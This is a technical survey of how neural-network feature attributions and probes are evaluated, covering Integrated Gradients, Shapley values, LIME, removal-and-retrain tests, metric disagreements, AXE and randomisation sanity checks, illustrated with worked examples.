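# Testing feature attributions and probes of deep networks against external standards

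## What attribution and probing methods report

Feature attribution and probing are two families of methods for explaining a trained neural network. An attribution scores how much each input feature (a pixel, a word, an applicant's income) contributed to one output of the model. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a chosen property, such as a word's part of speech, from the network's internal activations. The best-known methods date from 2013 to 2017. Demand for them grew because the most accurate networks tend to be incomprehensible even to experts, and because people were starting to use such networks in medicine, commerce and law.

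Attribution and probing methods always return a result, and it usually looks like an explanation. Checking whether it describes the network correctly requires evidence from outside the method.

### The network as a function

A network is a function $f$ that takes an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ and returns a number, for instance the score of the class "dog". Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, write it as a chain of simple steps:

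$$f(x) = W^m \phi(W^{m-1} \phi(\dots \phi(W^1 x + b^1) \dots) + b^{m-1}) + b^m$$

Training sets the weights $W$ and the constants $b$. The function $\phi$ is a simple non-linear function, often the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. The outputs of the intermediate steps are the network's activations, written $h_k$ for layer $k$. An attribution relates $x$ to $f(x)$, while a probe relates $h_k$ to a property the experimenter has chosen and need not involve $f(x)$.

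### Attribution methods

The oldest of these attributions is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as one feature changes:

$$a_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed the gradient of the network's score with respect to each pixel of an image and drew the magnitudes as a heat map, called a saliency map. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a pixel with a large gradient as one the network is looking at. This description claims more than the formula supports. The gradient measures how fast the score would change if the pixel changed slightly, and a feature can matter a great deal even when its gradient is zero.

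Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-feature example, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$. The output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, so using the gradient as the attribution assigns nothing to the model's only feature, even though that feature alone produced the output.

Their remedy is to compare the input with a second one, the reference input $x'$ (many papers, theirs included, call it the baseline). Integrated Gradients collects the gradient along the straight line from $x'$ to $x$ and multiplies by the distance each feature travelled:

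$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 g_i(t) \, dt$$

Here $g_i(t)$ is the gradient for feature $i$ at the point $(1 - t)\,x' + t\,x$, which lies a fraction $t$ of the way along the line. In the example, with $x' = 0$, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average gradient is 1/2 and the distance is 2, so the attribution is 1. For a real network, a program approximates the integral by a sum, usually with 20 to 300 steps. The method is meant to measure how much of the change in output between $x'$ and $x$ builds up through each feature along the line.

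Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness: the attributions sum to $f(x) - f(x')$. This follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. The rate at which $f$ changes along the line from $x'$ to $x$ is a sum with one term per feature, so integrating it splits the total change into one attribution per feature. Completeness is useful for catching arithmetic errors, and Sundararajan and colleagues tell users to check the sum and take more integration steps if it is off. But it is very little evidence that the split is right, since a rule that assigned the whole difference to the first feature in the list would also be complete. Wang and colleagues note that there are $d$ unknown scores and only one prediction to fix them, so infinitely many attributions fit.

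The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. Here the features are the players. Let $v(S)$ be the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ are present, and $N$ the set of all $d$ features. Then

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|! \, (d - |S| - 1)!}{d!} \left[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \right]$$

The Shapley value of feature $i$ is the average change in the output when feature $i$ is added, taken over all orders of adding the features one at a time. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based their SHAP method on this value. They proved that Shapley values are the only attributions that add up to the output, assign zero to missing features, and never lower a feature's score when the model changes so that the feature contributes more.

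The proof takes $v$ as given, but most networks cannot run with a feature missing, so someone has to decide what absence means. SHAP defines $v(S)$ as the average output over cases that share the values of the features in $S$. The usual shortcuts for computing it treat the features as independent, which amounts to filling in the missing features with values from other cases. The two methods can give very different scores. Suppose a model returns $x_1$, and $x_2$ always equals $x_1$ in the data. Filling in features independently gives $x_2$ a score of zero. Averaging over matching cases gives $x_2$ half the credit, because knowing $x_2$ is as good as knowing $x_1$, even though the model never uses $x_2$. The first calculation measures the effect of replacing a feature, while the second measures what one could predict from learning its value. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature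 Attribution*, advise anyone who publishes Shapley attributions to name the version they computed.

LIME also works by switching parts of the input off. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) cut a photograph into patches of similar pixels, make thousands of copies with random patches greyed out, and run the network on each copy. They then fit a linear model that predicts the network's output from which patches were left in. The fit gives more weight to copies close to the original and caps the number of patches the model may use. The model's coefficients are the attribution. They show which few patches best account for the output near this one input, as far as a linear model can. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that no selection of patches will explain why a model labels sepia photographs as "retro". Lundberg and Lee showed that, with a particular weighting of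 the copies and no cap on patches, the same regression returns Shapley values, the attributions used in SHAP.

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) applies to image networks with convolutional layers, in which each channel holds a coarse map of where some pattern occurs in the image. It averages the gradient of the class score over each channel to get that channel's weight, adds up the maps using these weights, and sets negative values to zero. For two networks widely used at the time, the result is a 14 × 14 heat map, which software then stretches over the image. The heat map shows which regions contain patterns that raise the class score. The method uses no reference input, its values need not add up to the output, and it discards evidence against the class when it sets negative values to zero.

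### Choosing the reference input

For Integrated Gradients, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference input that carries no signal and on which the model's score is near zero. A near-zero score is not enough alone, because an attacker can imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope so that the network's score for "elephant" is zero, and attributions measured from that picture would partly reflect the alteration. Sundararajan and colleagues use a black image for photographs and, for text, a list of zeros in place of each word's numerical code. For Shapley-type methods, *The Explanation Game* (2019) gives the common reference values as the model's average output or its output on something like an empty string.

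With a black image as the baseline $x'$, Integrated Gradients gives a score of exactly zero to any pixel that is already black, because it multiplies by $x_i - x_i'$. This happens even if the network recognises the animal by its black fur. Random noise would also represent the absence of an object. One reason "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" gives for preferring black is that the pictures may come out cleaner, which concerns the viewer's comfort more than the network.

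The effect of this choice is easiest to see with two features. Suppose a lender's model scores applicants by the lower of two marks, $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$, with $x_1$ for income and $x_2$ for repayment history. An applicant with marks of 1 and 3 scores 1. The table gives the attributions from two reference inputs and includes the product $x_1 x_2$, Sarpong and Commey's running example, for comparison. For the Shapley value, an absent feature takes its reference value.

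| Function and input | Reference input | Gradient | Integrated Gradients | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at (1, 3) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1/2, 1/2) |
| $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at (1, 3) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| $x_1 x_2$ at (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) |
| $x_1 x_2$ at (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

In the first row, a small rise in income would raise the score and a small rise in history would not, so the gradient is (1, 0). Income is the smaller mark all along the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 3), so Integrated Gradients attributes the whole score to income. The Shapley value averages over the two orders in which the marks can be added. In either order, the score stays at 0 after the first mark is added and rises to 1 after the second, so each mark gets 1/2.

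The reference input (1, 0) represents someone with the applicant's income but no repayment history. Only history differs between the two people, so both methods give it all the credit. Using (0, 0), which represents someone with neither income nor history, is a different comparison, and here the methods disagree: one gives income all the credit and the other gives it half. Income can therefore get all, half or none of the credit for the same model and applicant, without any arithmetic mistake. This example, which uses the minimum function, comes from Sundararajan and colleagues, who concede that a preference between the two methods' answers for (0, 0) seems "somewhat subjective".

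In the product rows, the gradient's two scores sum to 2, although the output rose only from 0 to 1. A reader who treated the scores as shares of the output would count the interaction twice.

### Probes

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the linear probe under that name. The experimenter takes a trained network and leaves its weights alone from then on. She gathers inputs with known labels for the property of interest, runs them through the network, and stores the activations $h_k$ at one layer. On part of this data she fits

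$$\mathrm{softmax}(W h_k + b)$$

where softmax turns a list of numbers into probabilities, one per label, and $W$ and $b$ are the probe's own parameters. She adjusts them to minimise cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the probability of the correct label shrinks. Then she measures the accuracy on inputs the probe has not seen, and repeats the procedure at other layers. *LPASS* (2025) describes the usual arrangement for language models, with one probe after each layer and simple targets such as the number of lines in a piece of code.

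Alain and Bengio fitted linear probes throughout ResNet-50, an image classifier, to predict the image's class. The error on held-out images fell almost steadily, from 99% for a probe on the raw input to 31% at the last block they measured. The class became easier for a linear classifier to pick out, although the network gained no information along the way. Each layer computes its activations from the layer before, so it can only keep or lose the information already there.

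One probing study describes a probe as a test of whether information about some factor is present at a given point in the model. Its own result shows that this slightly overstates what a probe can establish. A linear probe on the raw pixels was wrong 99% of the time, even though the pixels contain all the information the network receives about the image. A failed linear probe therefore does not show that the information is absent. A successful one shows that a linear rule can recover the property, but not whether the network uses it. Success is also weak evidence when the probe has many parameters, since a classifier with enough of them can fit even random labels.

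A probe can find only properties that someone has labeled, but a sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a combination of a few directions, and researchers hope each direction will stand for one concept. The superposition hypothesis motivates this method. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues, 2025) describes the hypothesis as the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, as overlapping directions.

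### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an opinion piece widely cited in later work on evaluation, distinguishes two qualities of explanations that papers had conflated. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the way the model reached its output, and plausibility is how convincing people find the explanation.

An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful to the model's computation. Suppose engineers train a text generator on explanations that people wrote, and attach it to a model that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. The generator produces fluent, sensible reasons because it learned from such reasons, but nothing in its training ties them to the predictive model's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a judge who reads them as the model's grounds may be in the worst position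 of all, worse than a judge who has no explanation. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and treats the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations as an ethical problem, because persuasion is a goal of the explainer and not evidence about the model.

The reverse case comes from the LIME paper. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood on snow and no husky did. On 60 further images, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. When it called a husky a wolf, LIME highlighted the snow. Snow is an absurd way to recognise a wolf, and only 12 of 27 graduate students with training in machine learning had named it as a possible feature before seeing the explanation. A reviewer who graded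 explanations by how sensible they looked would have given this one a low grade, even though it was a fair description of what the classifier depended on.

Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Any explanation short enough to read leaves out most of the computation, so a determined critic can always find somewhere it departs from the model. Jacovi and Goldberg call strict faithfulness a "unicorn" and ask instead how faithful a method is for a given model, task or region of inputs. It is sensible to read nearly every test of these methods this way, including the tests that a method fails.

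### The need for an external criterion

The wolf example is persuasive because the experimenters had planted the answer and so knew it beforehand. For an ordinary trained network, there is no independent record of its reasons. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the decision process as not directly observable. Anyone with access to the model can print out every weight and activation, but nobody has a translation of those numbers into statements like "it refused the loan because of the income" that was made without the method under test.

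Human judgement cannot establish whether an explanation accurately describes how a model works. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that if people already knew how the model worked, they would not need the explanation, so their ratings measure its plausibility. Labels for the correct answer have a similar defect, because they record what the model should have relied on, which may differ from what it used.

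Sundararajan and colleagues encountered this problem when their method attributed a network's output for a photograph of a cabbage butterfly to both the butterfly and the leaf beside it. One common test draws a box around the object and counts how much of the attribution falls inside, so it treats the attribution to the leaf as an error. But the network may well have learned that such butterflies sit on leaves, in which case the attribution is correct. They report that they could not think of an empirical test that distinguished errors in the method from errors in the model or side effects of altering the image, so they turned to axioms such as completeness. Axioms rule out some bad methods, but they constrain the form of an answer. The lender's model above had two complete attributions for the same applicant and reference input, and completeness gives no basis for choosing between them.

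An external criterion is a standard for judging an explanation that does not depend on the method that produced it. Experimenters can change an input or an activation and check whether the output responds as the explanation implies. They can run the same analysis on a random network or random labels, where there is nothing to find. They can build a known answer into a model and check whether the explanation shows it. They can test a probe on data unlike its training data, or measure whether people do a task better with the explanation. Legislators and courts set another standard by requiring decision-makers to give reasons to the people a decision affects.

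## Testing attributions by removing inputs

An attribution implies predictions that anyone able to run the model can check. If one word in a review scores 0.8 and another scores 0.1, deleting the higher-scoring word should change the output more. Rong, Leemann and colleagues report in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) that such tests are the most popular way to compare attribution methods for images.

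These tests are based on the premise that removing a feature changes the output if the model relies on that feature. This is false when features are redundant. If a model can get the same information from either of two columns, removing one may not change the output.

A further premise is that removing a feature takes away its information and does nothing else. But a removed pixel has to be replaced with something, such as grey, a blur or a value from another case, just as it does when computing Shapley values. Sarpong and Commey describe the choice of what counts as absence as often the most consequential one in Shapley-type attribution, and anyone running a removal test has to make that choice again.

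The argument also assumes that if removing one attribution's top features causes a larger change than removing another's, the first attribution is more faithful. That holds only if the separate scores of several features determine the effect of removing them together, which they don't when features interact.

### Deletion, insertion and related scores

Let $x_S$ be the input with every feature outside the set $S$ replaced by its reference value, and let $x_{-S}$ be the input with the features in $S$ replaced instead. Let $T_k$ be the set of the $k$ features with the highest attributions.

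The deletion test removes features from most to least important and records the output after each step. The insertion test starts from the reference input and adds features in the same order. Each curve reduces to its average height:

$$\mathrm{Del} = \frac{1}{d+1}\sum_{k=0}^{d} f(x_{-T_k}), \qquad \mathrm{Ins} = \frac{1}{d+1}\sum_{k=0}^{d} f(x_{T_k})$$

A good attribution has a low deletion score, because the model's output drops sharply early on, and a high insertion score, because the output recovers early. For photographs, programs usually remove a fixed share of the pixels at each step instead of one pixel.

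DeYoung and colleagues (2020), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for language models, defined two scores for a set $S$ of words that an explanation picks out:

$$\mathrm{comp}(S) = f(x) - f(x_{-S}), \qquad \mathrm{suff}(S) = f(x) - f(x_S)$$

Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's output after removing the chosen words, and higher is better. Sufficiency is the drop after removing all the other words, and lower is better.

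Infidelity, from Yeh and colleagues (2019), uses the sizes of the scores as well as their order. It treats the sum of the scores in a set as a forecast of the drop that removing the set will cause, and averages the squared error of that forecast over randomly chosen sets:

$$\mathrm{Infid}(a) = \mathbb{E}_S\left[\Big(\sum_{i \in S} a_i - \big(f(x) - f(x_{-S})\big)\Big)^2\right]$$

Their general formula allows any random change to the input, such as added noise, and multiplies each feature's score by the size of its change. The version here covers removal and uses scores that already include this multiplication.

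### A model on which the scores conflict

These scores can conflict even when removing features introduces no artifacts and nobody has made a mistake. For example, the function $f = \max(x_1, x_2) + 0.5\,x_3$ outputs 1.5 at the input (1, 1, 1). If removing a feature means setting it to 0, every feature has a Shapley value of 0.5, because $x_1$ and $x_2$ split the credit for the maximum and $x_3$ always contributes 0.5. Suppose the explanation has to name two features.

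| Pair named | Output without the pair | Comprehensiveness | Output with only the pair | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1, x_2$ | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| $x_1, x_3$ | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

The pair $\{x_1, x_2\}$ is better by comprehensiveness because the maximum falls sharply only when both of its inputs are removed. The pair $\{x_1, x_3\}$ is better by sufficiency because $x_1$ alone is enough to maintain the maximum, so adding $x_2$ contributes nothing. Both results are true of the model, since the features whose removal changes the output most differ from those that can reproduce it on their own. The Shapley values provide no basis for choosing between the two pairs.

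Deletion and insertion favor different rankings on the same model. The ranking $x_1, x_3, x_2$ has an average insertion height of 1.0, the best possible, but an average deletion height of 1.0, the worst possible. The ranking $x_1, x_2, x_3$ has an average height of 0.875 on both tests, which is better for deletion and worse for insertion.

Over all eight sets of features, weighted equally, the Shapley values have an infidelity of 0.125. For instance, they predict that removing $x_1$ alone will lower the output by 0.5, but the output doesn't change. Scoring every feature 0.375 gives the lowest possible infidelity, about 0.078. Those scores sum to 1.125, so they violate completeness, which requires a sum of 1.5. *Rethinking Robustness* (Kiourti, Singh and colleagues, 2025) uses a related score called fidelity, the correlation between summed attributions and output drops. Correlation doesn't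 depend on scale, so scoring every feature 0.5 would give the same fidelity as scoring every feature 0.375.

### Damaged inputs

The most common objection to removal tests is that filling in the removed inputs can put an example out of distribution, meaning unlike anything in the network's training data. A network may fail on a photograph with most of its pixels greyed out for that reason alone.

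Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. A ResNet-50 network trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs, classified 76.68% of intact test photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. They then trained new networks of the same design on photographs altered in the same way, and these reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed for classification had therefore survived, and the original network's accuracy fell mainly because it had never seen such pictures. Without retraining, they would have counted the whole drop as evidence that the removed pixels mattered.

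Hooker and colleagues' remedy is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". The experimenter computes an attribution for every training and test image, replaces the 10% of pixels ranked highest in each with the average colour, trains a new network from scratch on the altered training images, and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. The procedure is repeated at 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The better the attribution, the faster accuracy should fall. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 attribution methods on ImageNet and two smaller datasets, one of birds and one of food, and trained five networks for every combination. For comparison, they also tested a random ranking of pixels and a simple edge detector, neither of which uses the model.

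Hooker and colleagues showed why retraining matters on a small artificial problem with 16 features, only 4 of which carried information about the label. They ranked the uninformative features as most important and removed features in that order. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as though the ranking were good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until they had removed 75% of the features and began removing the informative ones.

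On the photographs, the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop (a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network) did worse than the random ranking at every level and on every collection. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of noisy copies of the image, did no better than random. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better. One squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and the other, VarGrad, takes their variance. Squaring without the noisy copies brought only a small gain. Hooker and colleagues left the reason for the large gain to future work.

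*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a similar result on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. For Integrated Gradients, DeepSHAP and Guided Backprop, accuracy did not fall until the experimenters had removed 70% of the pixels. The paper also gives a reason for caution, because Grad-CAM scored slightly better than the paper's own method, but only until the experimenters smoothed their method's maps.

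### Objections to retraining

The retrained network differs from the one the attribution explained. Hooker and colleagues concede this but argue that the results are still meaningful. If accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy does not drop, either the removed pixels were uninformative or other pixels carry the same information. In the second case, accuracy should fall sharply later, once all the pixels carrying that information have been removed.

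This reply works better for rankings of the evidence in a whole dataset than for claims about one network. In the earlier example, the classifier told wolves from huskies by the snow, so an attribution that highlights the snow is correct. But a network retrained on photographs without snow might learn to recognise the animals instead. Its accuracy would then hold up, and the correct attribution would score poorly on ROAR. ROAR measures how much information about the label remains after removal for a network of the same design to learn from, and the original network may have ignored much of that information.

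In the NeurIPS 2019 reviews of *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, one reviewer notes that the methods that did well in ROAR succeeded by removing whole objects. Removing a whole object is a good way to stop any network from naming it, but the whole object may not be a good description of what a particular network used.

Rong and colleagues found a different fault, in the pattern of missing pixels. Suppose the task is to say whether an object lies on the left or the right of a picture. A good attribution marks the object, so removal leaves a grey patch on the left or the right. The retrained network can now read the answer from the patch, accuracy stays high, and the good attribution looks bad. They state the general case with mutual information, written $I$, which measures how much knowing one thing tells about another. For the class $C$, the mask $M$ of removed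 pixels and the damaged image $\tilde{x}$:

$$I(\tilde{x}; C) = I(C; \tilde{x} \mid M) + I(C; M) - I(C; M \mid \tilde{x})$$

The left side limits how accurate a retrained network can be. The term $I(C; \tilde{x} \mid M)$ is the class information in the remaining pixel values, which is what a removal test should measure. The term $I(C; M)$ is the class information in the shape of the mask. The last term offsets $I(C; M)$, but it vanishes when the mask is plainly visible in the image, as when every removed pixel has the same reserved colour. Rong and colleagues report that masks from popular methods leak a lot of class information on real photographs. This leak may partly explain why Integrated Gradients did worse than random in ROAR, since a random mask reveals nothing about the class.

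Their own test, ROAD ("remove and debias"), hides the mask by filling each gap with a noisy interpolation of nearby pixels. They found that retraining no longer changed the results much with this filling, so ROAD skips it and saves up to 99% of the computation. Skipping retraining also answers the objection about testing a different network, because ROAD scores the original. The filling depends on neighbouring pixels resembling each other, which is why *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes ROAD as applicable only to images.

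A map's shape still influences its score under ROAD. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that blurring attribution maps, or replacing each value with the largest one nearby, lowered accuracy under ROAD in most comparisons, which counts as a better score. Neither operation uses the network, so neither can add information about it. Blurring could still really improve a map, just as averaging noisy measurements gives a better estimate without new data. But anyone comparing a smooth method such as Grad-CAM with a grainy one such as Integrated Gradients should at least blur the grainy maps too before drawing conclusions from the ranking.

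F-Fidelity, which Zheng and colleagues proposed in 2024, is a compromise between retraining the network and leaving it unchanged. They fine-tune the existing network on inputs with random parts masked, so that inputs with gaps fall within its training distribution. Because no attribution method chooses the masks, they reveal nothing about the class. During scoring, they remove a random selection of the features an attribution ranks highly, and keep the amount removed within the range used in fine-tuning. The fine-tuned network still differs from the one being explained, though presumably much less than a network trained from scratch would.

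### Whether the metrics rank methods alike

If the metrics all measured faithfulness, they should roughly agree on which methods are better. Tomsett and colleagues (2020) checked several tests that do not retrain the model, and Rong and colleagues describe the agreement among those tests as alarmingly low. Even within one test, removing the least important pixels first instead of the most important could reverse the ranking of methods. ROAD made the rankings from the two orders agree much better, so some of the disagreement came from how the removed pixels were filled in.

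Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying VXAI*, collected 362 publications on automatic evaluation of explanations and sorted their metrics into 41 groups. They report that the field still has no consensus on which to use. Zhang and McMillan (2025) show why the choice matters in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*. They scored eleven existing methods by insertion and deletion, with two networks and two collections of photographs. In all four settings, Integrated Gradients came last on insertion and first on deletion, so a paper that reported only one of the two scores could present it as the best method or the worst.

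A likely explanation is that Integrated Gradients scatters its high scores over many separate pixels. Blacking out scattered pixels in a photograph quickly disrupts a network's predictions, while a few scattered pixels on a black background show nothing recognisable. This would fit the experiments of Hooker and colleagues, in which Integrated Gradients looked effective until they retrained the network.

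In *DeepFaith*, Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic. They write ten metrics, including deletion, insertion and a correlation form of infidelity, in one notation and prove that a single attribution can be optimal on all of them. The proof assumes that some attribution attains the best possible correlation for every collection of feature sets. No such attribution exists for the three-feature model above. Removing $x_3$ alone lowers the output more than removing $x_2$ alone, so $x_3$ would need the higher score. But removing $x_1$ and $x_2$ together lowers the output more than removing $x_1$ and $x_3$ together, so $x_2$ would need the higher score. The theorem is valid, but a little redundancy is enough to make its premise false, and photographs and sentences are highly redundant. Some disagreement among metrics would therefore remain even with a perfect way of removing features.

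### The same output by another route

Insertion and deletion use only the network's final output, so a partly restored photograph could bring back the right output through internal features that played no part in the original prediction. Zhang and McMillan call this pathway rerouting, and they produced it deliberately. Their program, Ensemble Quantile Optimization (EQO), searches directly for the pixel ranking with the highest insertion score. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, it reached 0.849, while the best of eleven existing methods scored 0.566. Its maps were fragmented patches.

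To find out what produced the score, they took each intact photograph and switched off channels near the end of the network one at a time, always choosing the channel whose loss lowered the class probability most, until the probability had halved. Then they repeated the insertion test with these channels, which had supported the original prediction, still off. On ResNet-50, the other methods in the comparison kept between 38% and 46% of their insertion score, while EQO kept 82%. Every method kept nearly all of its score when the same number of random channels were switched off, so the losses were not a general effect of damaging the network.

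A second check replaced the photograph with an entirely black picture. EQO still found masks that made the network predict the requested class for 92.8% to 100% of the classes, depending on the network. A black picture contains no evidence for any class, so the evidence must have come from the pattern of masking.

Adding a rule that blocks any step pushing the internal activations away from their values on the intact photograph largely fixed both problems. The strictest form of the rule cut the success rate on black pictures to 0.1%, and the insertion score on ResNet-50 fell to 0.590, still slightly above the existing methods. Zhang and McMillan acknowledge that every insertion step changes the internal activations to some degree. They give no threshold beyond which the change disqualifies an attribution, so the check can rank methods but cannot certify any of them. It also separated methods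 less well on a vision transformer, a newer type of image network. Still, the check establishes that a high insertion score shows only that the retained pixels can produce the output on that background, and the network may have reached its original prediction another way.

### Metrics as targets

A metric is an external criterion only while it is independent of the method under test. If a method searches for the attribution that scores best on a metric, a good score on that metric shows that the search worked. This problem is common, and EQO is an extreme case. In every setting, it had the best insertion score and the worst (highest) deletion score, with one tie for worst.

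The dependence is often less visible. In *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) consider the broad class of metrics that change an input at random, use the attribution to predict the model's response, and score the error. For any such metric, one can define an attribution method that minimises the error, and it will score best by construction. Some well-known methods are minimisers of this kind. With squared error and random noise around the input, the minimiser is a form of LIME. It becomes the gradient as the noise shrinks towards zero, and SHAP with suitably weighted removal of features. The infidelity example above works the same way, since the scores of 0.375 come from an ordinary least-squares regression. When LIME and SHAP are compared on a metric of this class, the result depends mostly on which method perturbs the input the way the metric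 does.

Guo and colleagues train a network to produce attributions, using existing attributions that passed a filter on ten faithfulness metrics as training examples. The training objective includes the correlation that several of those metrics are based on. The researchers report that the network achieves the highest overall faithfulness on the same ten metrics. This is good evidence that the training works on new inputs, but weak evidence that the attributions describe the models better than those of rival methods, which had no such training. Kiourti and colleagues criticise GreedyAS on the same grounds, because its inventors judged it by the quantity it optimises.

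Optimising a metric is fine when it matches exactly what the user wants, such as the smallest set of words that preserves a verdict. The resulting attribution then needs checking in another way, as Zhang and McMillan did with deletion scores, internal channels and black pictures.

### AXE, a test without removal

Rawal and colleagues propose AXE, a metric that never alters an input. AXE takes the $n$ features with the largest attribution scores for one case and finds the $k$ cases in the dataset most similar in those features alone. It then predicts the model's output for the case from the model's outputs for these neighbours. An attribution method's score is the share of cases in which this prediction matches the model's output.

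They illustrate it with data in four clusters, centred on $(\pm 2, \pm 2)$, and a model that returns 1 whenever $x_1$ is positive. For a case near (2, 2), if the explanation names $x_1$, the neighbours all have positive $x_1$ and the model returns 1 for each of them, so the prediction is right. If the explanation names $x_2$, the neighbours come from two clusters with opposite outputs, so the prediction is no better than chance. They compare this with the prediction gap, which is the average change in output after random changes to the top feature. The gap is zero for both explanations until the changes are large enough to push $x_1$ below zero, and by then many of the altered points lie outside the data.

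In their main experiment, Rawal and colleagues tested the metrics against an earlier attack that deceives LIME and SHAP. The attack builds models whose predictions depend on sex or race for real cases but on a harmless feature for the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP generate, so both methods name the harmless feature. Rawal and colleagues rebuilt ten such models from lending and criminal-justice data and checked whether each metric scored explanations that named the protected feature above those that named a decoy. AXE did so for all ten models, scoring the protected feature between 0.955 and 1 and the decoys between 0.68 and 0.765. The prediction gap for important features failed for three models and its counterpart for unimportant features failed for seven, a combined failure rate of 50%.

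AXE is an advance against this attack, but, like Shapley values that average over matching cases, it can credit a feature that the model never uses. An explanation that names an exact copy of the feature the model uses scores as well as one that names the feature itself. The decoys in the experiment scored clearly lower because they were poor stand-ins for sex and race. A postcode that tracked race closely would have been much harder to tell apart from race. An auditor who wants to know which of two correlated columns a lender's model uses has to change one of them and run the model, which is the kind of intervention AXE avoids. Rawal and colleagues also limit the method to tabular data. Finding near neighbours by a few pixels at fixed positions would make little sense for photographs.

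### Stability under small changes

Another family of tests changes the input slightly and checks whether the attribution stays the same. The usual measure, sensitivity, is the largest distance between the attribution of an input and the attributions of nearby inputs with the same predicted class:

$$\max_{\|z - x\| \le r} \; \|a(z) - a(x)\|$$

Lower values count as better. The measure addresses a practical concern, since researchers have found imperceptible changes to a photograph that greatly change its attribution without changing the predicted class.

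Kiourti and colleagues object that a network may respond differently to inputs that look alike to a person. In one of their examples, adding random noise of up to 0.05 to each pixel left an image visually similar to the original, but the network misclassified about half of the noisy copies. At 0.06 it misclassified 85%. Discarding the misclassified copies does not solve the problem, because the network's score for the class may change a lot even when the predicted class stays the same. If the network responds differently to two inputs, their attributions ought to differ, and a test that penalises this difference measures the fragility of the network. Kiourti and colleagues therefore compare attributions only between inputs that are close together and receive nearly the same score for the predicted class. They train a generative network for each image to produce such inputs.

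Even this version cannot stand in for a test of faithfulness, because a method that returned the same attribution for every input would be perfectly stable. A faithful method can also be unstable. Under the lender's model $\min(x_1, x_2)$, applicants with marks of (1.00, 1.01) and (1.01, 1.00) are nearly identical, and both score exactly 1. The gradient is (1, 0) for the first and (0, 1) for the second, which is correct in both cases because only raising the lower mark would help. Shapley values with a reference input of (0, 0) split the credit equally for both applicants, so they are perfectly stable but don't show an applicant which mark to improve, as the gradient does.

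## Comparing trained networks with random ones

An attribution method can return nearly the same map for every network, in which case its maps are not evidence of what a particular network learned. Experimenters check for this with a random control. They run the same analysis on a network with random weights, or on one trained on meaningless labels, and see whether the explanation changes.

The check is necessary because some popular attribution methods produce maps that closely resemble the output of an edge detector, which traces the outlines in a photograph without using a network. A viewer who sees a bird's outline in a saliency map may conclude that the network recognised the bird by its shape, when the outline came directly from the photograph.

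### Randomising weights and labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) applied two such controls to attributions in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the weight test, they replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random ones cumulatively, layer by layer, from the output to the input. After each step they recomputed the attribution and compared it with the original. In a variant, they randomised one layer and left the rest as trained.

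The label test trains a second network of the same design on the same images after shuffling the labels. Large networks can memorise shuffled labels, and the ones tested this way reached more than 95% accuracy on their training images but performed at chance on new ones. If an attribution method gives similar maps for both networks, it cannot be explaining the relation between images and labels, because only one of the networks had such a relation to learn.

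Adebayo and colleagues measured the similarity between two maps using Spearman's rank correlation, which compares how the maps rank the pixels. They computed it both with and without the signs of the attributions. They also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the maps patch by patch, and a measure that compares the directions of their edges.

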